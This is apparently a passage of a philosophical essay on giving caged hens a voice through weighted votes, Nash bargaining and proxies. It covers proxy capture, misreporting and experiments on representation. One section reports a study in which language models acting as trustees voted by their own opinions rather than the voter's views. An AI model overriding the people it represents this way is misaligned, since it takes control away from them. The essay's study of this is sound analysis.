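Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their principle to majority voting. For each pair of options, a voter's weight is the difference between what the two options are worth to that voter. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winning side always gains more in total than the losing side loses. The formula can also give more weight to gains for the badly off, which would help caged hens.

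These weights also prevent the kind of voting cycle that earlier let whoever set the agenda pick the winner. In that example of three equal blocs, suppose A is worth 10 to the first bloc, 0 to the second and 2 to the third; B is worth 1, 3 and 0; and C is worth 0, 2 and 3. When votes are weighted by stakes, A beats B by 11 to 3 and C by 10 to 3, so A wins regardless of the order in which the parliament votes.

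Brighouse and Fleurbaey also base their principle on equal respect and autonomy. Autonomy is an awkward basis for giving votes to hens, since a human trustee would cast them. But they derive the principle from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should have effective representation in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves if they can, and otherwise a trustee should exercise their share of power. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are thinking of children, future generations and people with serious cognitive disabilities, and they say animals could be included too.

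They think the electorate as a whole can be the trustee for future generations, partly because most voters have children or may still have them. Voters have no such tie to hens, so making the electorate the hens' trustee would leave the hens dependent on human goodwill again.

### Unequal votes and who measures the stakes

Many people distrust any scheme that resembles John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject. Knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, and experts can already influence a decision by persuading voters. The same reasoning answers Vink's argument for giving humans' political input more weight, since humans' considered opinions can influence the debate without adding weight to their votes.

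In their view, equal respect supports equal votes only when people have roughly equal stakes, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes put those with the most to lose under the control of people who are hardly affected. They also point out that every election gives outsiders a weight of zero, so unequal weights are nothing new.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule, under which a person's weight in a decision is their share of the decision's total effect on everyone's interests. They consider the worry that the rich would get more votes because they own more. They reply that a large sum needn't mean a strong interest, that poorer people often have competing interests in the same decision, and that autonomy may matter more for those who have little of it.

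The worry also arises for hens. A farmer who would lose her business if parliament banned cages might have a stake of 0.3, which would give her 300 times as many votes as a shopper. Angell and Huseby would exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. If "others" includes hens, the farmer's interest in keeping cages might not count at all. The outcome could then depend more on how widely the designers drew that exclusion than on any measurement.

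Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a theory of social justice should determine how to measure a stake. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should settle the matter democratically, whereas this scheme would set everyone's voting weight by a theory nobody had voted for. They also object that someone who is badly off but barely affected could outweigh someone whose whole life depends on the decision. This second objection doesn't fit the formula well, because a voter's weight in it is the difference between two options, so a person whom the decision barely affects gets little weight unless the priority for the badly off is extreme.

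Their first objection is harder to answer, and it applies to their own rule once animals are involved. Comparing a hen's stake with a person's requires taking a position on how much a hen's feelings matter, and people disagree about that.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who could measure stakes accurately would still need a vote, because knowing how much a decision matters to someone doesn't reveal which option that person prefers. With hens, we often know which option is better for them but not how much it matters. Few people doubt that hens would be better off outside cages, but nobody knows how large the gain is compared with the price of eggs. Since everyone knows how the hens' proxy will vote, the result depends mostly on whoever estimates the hens' stake.

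A small error in that estimate can change the outcome, because a majority vote between two blocs gives the whole decision to the larger one. If the hens' true share of the stakes is 51 per cent and officials put it at 49, the hens lose completely. Angell and Huseby accept that an official body might find the information very hard to collect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a general guide and don't expect anyone to apply it exactly. For hens, officials might apply it roughly by sorting decisions into a few classes, such as farming, land use and pensions, and fixing the proxy's share for each class in advance. Farmers and animal advocates would then argue about the classes, but less often than if officials measured the stakes afresh for every decision.

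### Two decisions in one bargain

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should get the same total amount of voting power and divide it among decisions as they choose. Voters would then reveal their own stakes, so no official would have to estimate them. Angell and Huseby object that this makes a person's say in one decision depend on how many other decisions affect them.

Letting each side divide its votes across decisions could give hens a strong say where they need it, even if their proxy has fewer votes in total. Suppose the humans have 80 votes and the proxy has 20, and they have to decide how farmers house hens and, separately, everything else. Housing is 5 per cent of what the humans care about and all that the proxy cares about. If each side divides its votes accordingly, the proxy wins on housing by 20 to 4. But the humans could win both decisions by misrepresenting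 their priorities and putting 79 votes on housing and one on everything else.

Bargaining over both decisions together can also give the hens what matters most to them without changing their proxy's weight. Suppose the humans value getting their way on housing at 5 and on everything else at 95, while the proxy values housing at 100 and everything else at 0. The proxy's weight is 0.2, and both sides get zero if they fail to agree.

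If they bargain over housing alone, let p be the probability that housing goes the hens' way. The weighted Nash rule then maximises

(100p)^0.2 × (5(1 − p))^0.8.

The 100 and the 5 don't affect where the maximum lies, so it is at p = 0.2, as in the land problem. The hens therefore have a one-in-five chance, even though the humans hardly care about housing.

In a joint bargain, the humans get their way on everything else, because this costs the proxy nothing. Their total gain is 95 + 5(1 − p), or 100 − 5p. If the proxy's weight is w, the product to maximise is

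(100p)^w × (100 − 5p)^(1 − w).

As before, the product peaks where the proportional gain from a slightly higher p, w/p, equals the proportional loss, 5(1 − w)/(100 − 5p). That happens when

p = 20w.

A weight of 0.01 now gives the hens a one-in-five chance. With a weight of 0.05 or more, p is 1 and the proxy wins on housing outright. A small weight for the hens is enough to justify conceding housing completely, because the humans lose only a twentieth of their total gain by doing so.

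This result depends on what happens without a deal. If the parties bargained separately, the humans could expect 4 points from housing and 95 from everything else, or 99 in all. The joint bargain leaves them with 95, but they accept it because without a deal they would lose everything else as well. If the fallback were the outcome of the separate bargains, they would refuse, since the proxy has nothing to offer in exchange for the 4 points.

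Both sides gain from combining the decisions only if the proxy cares at least a little about something other than housing. Suppose the proxy values housing at 95 points and everything else at 5, the humans value them the other way round, and the two sides disagree about both. If they bargain over each decision separately, the proxy has a one-in-five chance of getting its way on each, so the hens can expect 20 points and the humans 80. In a joint bargain, the hens get housing and the humans get everything else, which gives each side 95. The proxy has given up its one-in-five chance of deciding everything else, which was worth 1 point to the hens but reduced the humans' expected total by 19.

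Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses in which the stakes can be higher for one party. A decision can matter more to that party than to the other, or more to that party than most of its own decisions do. The Nash rule responds only to stakes in the second sense. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise suggest that, when someone faces several choices, it seems appropriate to give priority in each to the moral theory that considers it more important than the others.

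Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle uses the other sense, so joint bargaining can't fully replace it. A proxy for creatures with one very faint preference would win the joint bargain as easily as the hens' proxy does, if humans cared as little about the matter as they do in the hens' case. Even in joint bargaining, strength of feeling can affect the outcome only through the proxy's weight.

### Small and grand worlds

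Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. Her utilitarian theory slightly favours the killing and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. Her common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people.

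If Jenny treats these as separate problems, she tosses a coin for each under the Nash rule. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scores, the expected value is then zero on both theories. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate choices small worlds and the combined one a grander world.

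How much the bargain covers matters for hens too. In the table, the proxy's weight stays at 0.2 and the humans' value for housing stays at 5, but what else is in the bargain changes. As before, the proxy cares only about housing, and both sides get nothing without a deal.

| Value to humans of the other matters in the bargain | Chance that housing goes the hens' way | Weight the proxy needs to win outright |
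|---|---|---|
| 0 (housing alone) | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 95 | 1 | 0.05 |

Putting every decision into one bargain would avoid choosing arbitrarily which decisions to bundle together, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this completely impractical. Even 20 yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a million ways. A usable rule should therefore give roughly the same answer however people divide up their decisions, and the Nash rule doesn't.

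A weighted sum gives the same answer whatever else is under discussion, as long as the value of one decision doesn't depend on another. Housing the hens well always scores 0.2 × 100, or 20, and housing them badly always scores 0.8 × 5, or 4. But the sum depends on comparing the hens' points with the humans'. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gave the problem of small worlds as one of two reasons for tentatively preferring a version of the sum. In the published version of their paper, from 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

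Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, is less worried. He imagines a student who is 60 per cent confident that reducing poverty matters most and 40 per cent confident that reducing existential risk does. If the student divided a career between the two in that ratio, they would probably fail at both. If the student considers career and donations together, a bargain between the two theories might combine a career in one field with larger donations to the other. Plant concludes that the complexity of such decisions in practice isn't a reason to abandon bargaining, since planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts.

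That reply works well for one person, who has no reason to cheat herself. It works less well between humans and hens, because whoever sets the agenda can choose which issues are bargained over together to suit their own interests. A government that wanted to keep cages could bargain over housing alone, and this would look like routine procedure. The hens' proxy would need a right to link housing to other issues.

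### One global bargain

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should respond to everyone's values, not only to those of whoever controls it. Discussing the proposal online, he recommended a single global Nash bargain over everything people value, instead of separate bargains over particular issues. In his example, one person cares about wild-animal suffering and another about hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Neither cares about the other's concern, so they can agree on a future with plenty of hedonium and no wild-animal suffering.

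John's parties are people, so animals benefit only if some people care about them. A global bargain could still give a small minority great influence. If 5 per cent of people cared about nothing except hen housing and everyone else gave it 5 points out of 100, that minority would win outright under the formula above, provided nobody got anything without a deal.

The bargain also relies on people reporting their values honestly. If the humans in the earlier example claimed to value housing at 50 instead of 5, the hens' chance would fall from 1 to 0.4, and the humans' real gain would rise from 95 to 98. A parliament could not prevent this, though an AI that could read people's values directly might.

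John himself describes the global bargain as ideal in theory but very hard to carry out. He expects that making it manageable would sacrifice someone's interests or some desirable feature of the method.

A series of deals over time would be more practical. Plant gives the example of two friends who always eat at vegan restaurants because one insists on it, while the other chooses the bar when they go out for drinks. The stronger party could impose its choice, but Plant expects it to hold back because it will want the weaker party's help later. Humans seldom need anything from hens that they can't take, so they would have little reason to keep a promise to hens. The proxy should therefore try to get the new hen houses before it gives up its votes on other matters.

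### When trading fails

Trading across decisions helps most when each side cares about different things. If h is the number of points out of 100 that humans give to the matter the hens care about, the earlier derivation gives a general result:

hens' chance = w × 100/h, up to a maximum of 1.

With a weight of 0.2, the hens win outright if h is 20 or less. If h is 50, their chance of winning is 0.4. If the dispute is about land and humans give it 95 points, the hens' chance is 0.21, barely higher than if the parties had bargained over land alone. When both sides want the same thing most, the proxy's weight matters almost as much as it did before they combined the decisions.

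Spreading wild nature to other planets could produce a conflict of this kind. Some people might want it more than anything, while a proxy for the animals that would live there might want above all to prevent it. John discusses a case in which 49 per cent of people want to spread nature, 1 per cent care about wild-animal suffering and the rest don't mind. If the two groups' aims are directly opposed, he expects the 1 per cent to reduce the effort only slightly.

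He hopes that they can find a compromise, such as spreading life that can't feel, or looking after the animals that can. People who wanted green planets might agree to plants alone, but people who wanted herds and their predators would lose much of what they cared about, and perhaps no concession on other matters would make up for it.

Trading also fails when the proxy has nothing to give up, and weighting by stakes can put it in that position. Suppose two human parties hold 42 and 38 seats in a parliament of 100, and the hens' proxies hold 20. When the human parties disagree about the retirement age, the proxies can offer their votes to whichever party will ban cages. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, the proxies would have more votes on cages but none to offer on the retirement age, because hens have no stake in it.

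Giving the proxies the same 20 seats for every decision avoids the need to measure stakes, but it lets representatives of hens decide when people may retire. Workers would have good reason to resent that, and the two human parties could end the proxies' influence by agreeing to vote together whenever the proxies tried to bargain. Extra votes on cages would be safer for the hens if the officials who set the number of votes were fair. If the designers gave the proxies both, the hens' interest in housing would count twice, through the extra votes on cages and through whatever the proxies gained by trading their votes on pensions.

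## Whether the proxy speaks for those it represents

Every example so far assumes that the hens' proxies want what is good for hens. But hens have no control over their proxy, so it may serve whoever appoints it, pays it or writes its software. The weight meant for the hens then becomes extra weight for that person or group.

Suppose egg farmers have a weight of 0.1 in the land bargain, other humans have 0.7, and the hens' proxy has 0.2. If the farmers choose the proxy and it argues for whatever they want, the weighted Nash rule gives the farmers 0.3 of the land instead of 0.1, and the hens get none. The slave states' extra seats in the House of Representatives worked much the same way.

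### Farmers, activists or a lottery

In a parliament, a captured proxy can leave the hens worse off than if they had no proxy. Suppose there are 80 human delegates and 20 for the hens, and two bills come up. One would move hens from cages to barns, and the human delegates support it 45 to 35. The other would pay egg farmers a subsidy that doesn't affect hens, and the human delegates oppose it 45 to 35.

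| Who chooses the hens' 20 delegates | Moving hens to barns | Subsidy for egg farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (hens have no seats) | passes, 45–35 | fails, 35–45 |
| Farmers | fails, 45–55 | passes, 55–45 |
| Activists who want better conditions | passes, 65–35 | fails, 35–65 |
| Activists who want egg farming to end | fails, 45–55 | fails, 35–65 |
| A lottery among citizens | passes, 56–44 | fails, 44–56 |

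The farmers' delegates keep the hens in cages and also win the farmers a subsidy. Activists who want egg farming to end might also vote against the barns, because people may feel better about eating eggs from more comfortable hens. The legal scholar Gary Francione has long opposed welfare reforms partly for this reason. These activists could be right about what is best for hens in the long run, but the hens now in cages would be worse off, and nobody can ask them whether they accept that.

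The lottery row assumes that citizens drawn by lot vote as the human delegates do, so the hens' 20 seats become extra human seats and change neither result. A lottery stops any group from picking the delegates in advance, but the people drawn would probably know little about hens and would depend on whoever briefed them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) raises similar worries about "investor assemblies", in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would write voting guidelines for fund managers. The people who accept the invitation may be unusual, and powerful companies may find ways to influence them.

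### What a proxy can gain by misreporting

A loyal proxy may also be tempted to lie on the hens' behalf. Most of the rules depend on how much each party gains from each outcome, and the hens' proxy reports the hens' gains. Under a weighted sum, the proxy can win nearly all the land by exaggerating those gains enough. The random dictator rule doesn't use gains, so exaggerating them achieves nothing.

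The Nash rule falls between these two. The proxy gains nothing by exaggerating how intensely hens feel, but it can gain by misstating how quickly extra land loses value to them. Economists usually discuss this in terms of risk aversion, which means preferring a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result. If hens' utility is the square root of their share, for example, they value a guaranteed quarter of the land as much as an even chance of getting all of it or none.

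In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a more risk-averse party gets less in Nash bargaining. That is why the hens in the earlier example, whose utility was the square root of their share, got only a ninth of the land. Their proxy could have got them a fifth by claiming that their utility was proportional to their share, as the humans' was. To get them more than a fifth with a lie of this kind, it would have had to claim that each extra strip of land was worth more to hens than the one before.

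The theorem is less robust than it looks. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that it depends on how the parties feel about gambles that could end in a breakdown of the talks or something nearly as bad. For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more cautious about all other gambles and still drives a harder bargain against every opponent. How hard a bargain a party drives depends on how much a little more land would raise its utility, in proportion to the utility it already has at the point of agreement. A dishonest proxy could therefore describe the hens' attitude to good outcomes accurately and lie only about bad ones, by claiming that a small plot is barely better than none.

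Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that it is odd for risk aversion to matter when the agreed division involves no gamble. In the standard theory, one curve describes both a party's dislike of gambles and how quickly extra land loses its value. When Volij and Winter used a theory that separates the two, the division no longer depended on how risk-averse the parties were. This suggests that the Nash rule penalises hens because extra land quickly loses value to them, not because they are cautious. It also makes the proxy's report harder to check, because biologists can test whether animals prefer a steady supply of food to a variable one, but the results wouldn't show how much a second hectare is worth to a flock.

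Sometimes a proxy gains by exaggerating the hens' caution instead. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that a more risk-averse party can get better terms when an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal, because the other side has to compensate it for the risk. Suppose hens have to move to use their new land, and the move has a one-in-ten chance of spreading a disease. If it does, they end up worse off than before, and the loss is as large as the gain from nine tenths of the land would be. If their utility is otherwise proportional to land, and the parties don't draw lots, the weighted Nash rule gives them 28 per cent of the land. If their proxy claims that hens mind losses twice as much as they value gains, they get 36 per cent. Osborne also found, in a simple model where bargainers don't know everything about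 each other, that a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

Human delegates can also lie, but the people they represent can contradict them. If a farmer's delegate says that losing a field would ruin her, parliament can ask the farmer and look at her accounts. It can't ask a hen whether her proxy is telling the truth. Hens will push through a heavy door to reach a nest, which is good evidence that they want one, but no experiment of that kind can show whether they would have approved a deal made on their behalf.

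### Experiments on speaking for the absent

In the bargaining games with a powerless third player, nobody spoke for that player. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of giving absent parties a representative. In the experiment, 180 Japanese university students formed 12 chains of five three-person groups, and the groups in each chain took turns. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to split the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller one left them unchanged. In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate for later groups, although that member's pay still came from the present group's money.

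Groups with a proxy chose the smaller, sustainable sum in 21 of 35 cases (60 per cent), compared with 7 of 25 (28 per cent) for groups without one. The proxy had no extra vote and seems to have persuaded other members. In groups with a proxy, 54 per cent of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable sum, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without one.

The proxy made the most difference in groups where not every student generally cared about other people's outcomes as well as their own, according to a questionnaire. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a proxy chose the sustainable sum, and none of the nine without one did. When all three members cared about others' outcomes, 8 of 14 groups with a proxy and 7 of 16 without one chose it, a difference too small to mean much.

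The evidence is weaker than 60 groups would suggest, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Among the first groups in each chain, five of the seven with a proxy chose the sustainable sum, compared with one of the five without. This difference is in the same direction as the overall result, but the sample is very small. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that students may have done what they thought their professors wanted. The proxies weren't fully reliable either, since ten of the 33 who expressed a final opinion favoured taking the larger sum. Their job was also easy in one respect, because they knew that later groups would want money, whereas a proxy for hens first has to find out what hens want.

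Kamijo also worked on a later experiment, *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), which gave proxies an extra vote. The idea comes from the demographer Paul Demeny's proposal that parents vote on behalf of their children. Two of three players voted either to give everyone 500 yen or to take 600 each and leave 300 for the third player, who represented the future and had no vote. The 321 students said how they would vote in each role before learning their own.

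When each voter had one vote, 35 to 37 per cent of the students chose the equal split. In one version of the experiment, one of the two voters then received a second vote to cast on behalf of the future player. About 70 per cent of these second votes went to the equal split, compared with 31 per cent of the same students' first votes. In the other version, one voter received a second vote without explanation.

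The explanation seems to have affected voters who had only one vote. Their support for the equal split fell from 35 to 30 per cent without the explanation, but stayed about the same with it, at 37 and then 38 per cent. The fall is only marginally significant, but it contradicts a theory the experiment tested, that people vote more generously when their vote is less likely to decide the result. The paper suggests that people may vote more selfishly if they see the second vote as "undue amplification" of someone else's interests. Kamijo's *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* likewise concludes that proxy voting helps future generations only if people accept it as legitimate.

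These figures can be used to estimate how much the proxies' unreliability hurt the future player. If everyone who gave their first vote to the equal split also gave it their second, it would win about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when each voter has one vote. If every proxy used the second vote as instructed, the equal split would win about 57 per cent of the time.

Resentment could cancel the advantage the hens get from their seats. If 70 per cent of the hens' 20 delegates voted in the hens' interest, they would add 14 votes for the barns and 6 against, a net gain of eight. If support among the 80 human delegates fell by five percentage points, as it did among the students who got no explanation, four of them would change sides. That would shift the margin back by eight votes, leaving no net gain. Designers should expect some backlash, but students dividing a few hundred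 yen are a poor guide to how large it would be in a parliament.

Giving proxies an extra vote may also change how they cast their own. In an online version, members of the public voted on how much of their payment to give to organisations that help future generations. Women with children under the voting age chose larger donations than other people when everyone had one vote, but not when they had a second vote to cast for their children. Perhaps some of them felt that the second vote already covered their children's interests.

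### Language models as representatives

A language model has no farm to protect and could represent hens at very little cost. Researchers have begun to study models as representatives, but so far only for humans. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model acting as a delegate, which votes as the person would, with one acting as a trustee, which votes for what it judges to be in the person's interest.

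They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models then predicted how each voter would vote on a range of policies, which was the delegate's task. For the trustee's task, the models estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit that voter, and one version combined the estimates as

α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit.

The trustee voted for whichever answer scored higher, so when α was low, it voted mainly for the voter's long-term interests. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without mentioning a voter.

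On policies that divide experts, the models voted in line with their own opinions more often as trustees than as delegates. GPT-4o's votes matched its own opinion 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a long-term trustee. For Republican profiles, the average match across models rose from 19 to 62 per cent. On the policy that people should eat less meat to protect the environment, GPT-4o voted in line with its own opinion for 69 per cent of the profiles as a delegate and for all of them as a trustee.

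On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination for schoolchildren, most of the models moved closer to the experts when they acted as trustees. But every model's own views already agreed with the experts on those policies, so the experiment can't show whether the models reasoned carefully about a voter's interests or fell back on those views.

Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may drift less or more. The voters were also invented, so nobody knows how they would have voted. Researchers could fix both problems by repeating the test with current models and real people, but they couldn't do the same for hens. Hens cast no votes for a model to imitate, so a model representing them has to be a trustee, and researchers have no baseline for measuring its drift. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustee-like systems could concentrate power in the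 companies that provide the models. If such a company programmed the hens' proxy, the company's own assumptions about farming would carry 20 per cent of the weight.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* shows what checks are possible when the people represented can speak. Fund managers usually vote on behalf of their funds' investors. When the investment company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. Fulay and colleagues therefore suggest giving each investor a language model that learns their preferences and votes for them, weighted by their share of the fund's money. Researchers could compare its predictions with the investor's real votes. The model would explain each vote, and the investor could correct it.

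Nobody had tried Fulay and colleagues' scheme when they proposed it, and part of it would be hard to check even with humans. They hope that models will eventually predict how an investor would vote with much more time and knowledge, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. An investor could at least read the model's reasoning and say whether it was convincing, but hens can't, and they have no investment that would determine how much weight they get.

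Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, would have a single AI system imagine the whole negotiation. Ideally, it would find the agreement with the largest Nash product for everyone affected. Since that takes time and computing power, it would follow simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a bargain only in unusual or important ones. In one formulation, it picks the method with the highest expected value of

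Nash product − cost of using the method.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague whom nobody can reach. Half were hard cases, in which breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models that simulated a bargain gave nearly perfect answers, while models that followed rules did badly on the hard cases. However, the colleague could complain afterwards, unlike a voiceless being. Levine and colleagues also set the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought the parties would agree to, so a high score doesn't show that a model can accurately represent a real absent person.

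Adding hens to a simulated bargain would be easy, because the model only has to simulate one more party. But the same model would then supply the hens' wishes, the farmers' wishes and the verdict. The formula also makes the choice of whether to simulate a bargain depend on the scale used to record gains, a problem that the Nash rule normally avoids. If someone recorded the hens' gains as numbers a tenth as large, the product of the gains would be a tenth as large too, while the effort of simulating a bargain would stay the same. The model would then be more likely to use an existing rule instead, and people wrote most of those about hens with human interests in mind.

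### Less weight, a narrower mandate or several rivals

Suppose the designers think the hens' proxy has a 70 per cent chance of pursuing the hens' interests and a 30 per cent chance of serving somebody else. They might multiply its weight by 0.7, as they would if they doubted that hens were sentient. Its weight would fall from 0.2 to 0.14, and the land the hens could expect to benefit from would fall from 0.14 to 0.098.

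This seems to penalize the hens for their proxy's faults. Doubt about whether hens are sentient is doubt about whether they have a claim at all, but an unreliable proxy doesn't weaken their claim. When a guardian mismanages a child's inheritance, a court replaces the guardian rather than giving part of the money to the child's cousins.

Defenders of the cut can reply that a disloyal proxy's weight was never really the hens'. Cutting it mainly takes influence away from whoever captured the proxy, and the hens may even gain, as they would if the farmers' delegates lost their seats. Whether they gain depends on how much harm a disloyal proxy does. Let r be the chance that the proxy is loyal, and suppose that land in a disloyal proxy's hands does hens h times as much harm as the same land in loyal hands does good. A weight of w is then worth

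w × (r − (1 − r) × h)

to the hens. If r is 0.7, this is positive unless h is more than about 2.3. If h is 1, it is positive whenever the proxy is more likely to be loyal than not.

The reply is right about very bad proxies, but it doesn't support a proportional cut. Since the expression is linear in w, the hens do best if the proxy has either its full weight or none. Only the interests of the other parties, who lose land to whoever captured the proxy, could justify a weight in between. The designers could meet that concern without reducing the hens' share by reserving 0.2 of the land for hens, letting the proxy manage 0.14 and leaving 0.06 untouched until they found a better proxy. This doesn't work for votes, since an uncast vote helps the other side.

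A narrower mandate limits what a captor can gain. If the hens' delegates could vote only on how farmers treat hens, farmers couldn't use them to win the subsidy, though they could still use them to keep the cages. The delegates could also no longer trade votes on other matters for better housing, which earlier made a small weight very effective. The designers could instead leave the proxy free to bargain but require it to support anything that experiments have clearly shown hens to want, such as nests. The farmers' delegates would then find it harder to claim that hens are content without nests.

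Several rival proxies could share the weight. If farmers and activists each chose a proxy with a weight of 0.1, neither could misuse more than half of the hens' land. If three proxies decided by majority and each was right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 78 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent with five proxies. These figures assume that the proxies' mistakes are independent. Five copies of one language model would probably make the same mistakes, so they would be little better than one. If each proxy were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be right less often than a single proxy.

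Rival proxies can also challenge each other's claims about the hens, which the hens can't do. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI debaters could each represent a different stakeholder, with a human committee accepting or rejecting the bargain they reach. Two debaters could both represent the hens, each with a reason to expose the other's false claims. But most of the committee's members would eat eggs, so they would have a stake in the outcome, and the more persuasive debater might be wrong. Experiments could settle some disputes, such as whether hens use perches when they have them, but not whether hens would accept ten more years in cages in exchange for an end to egg farming.
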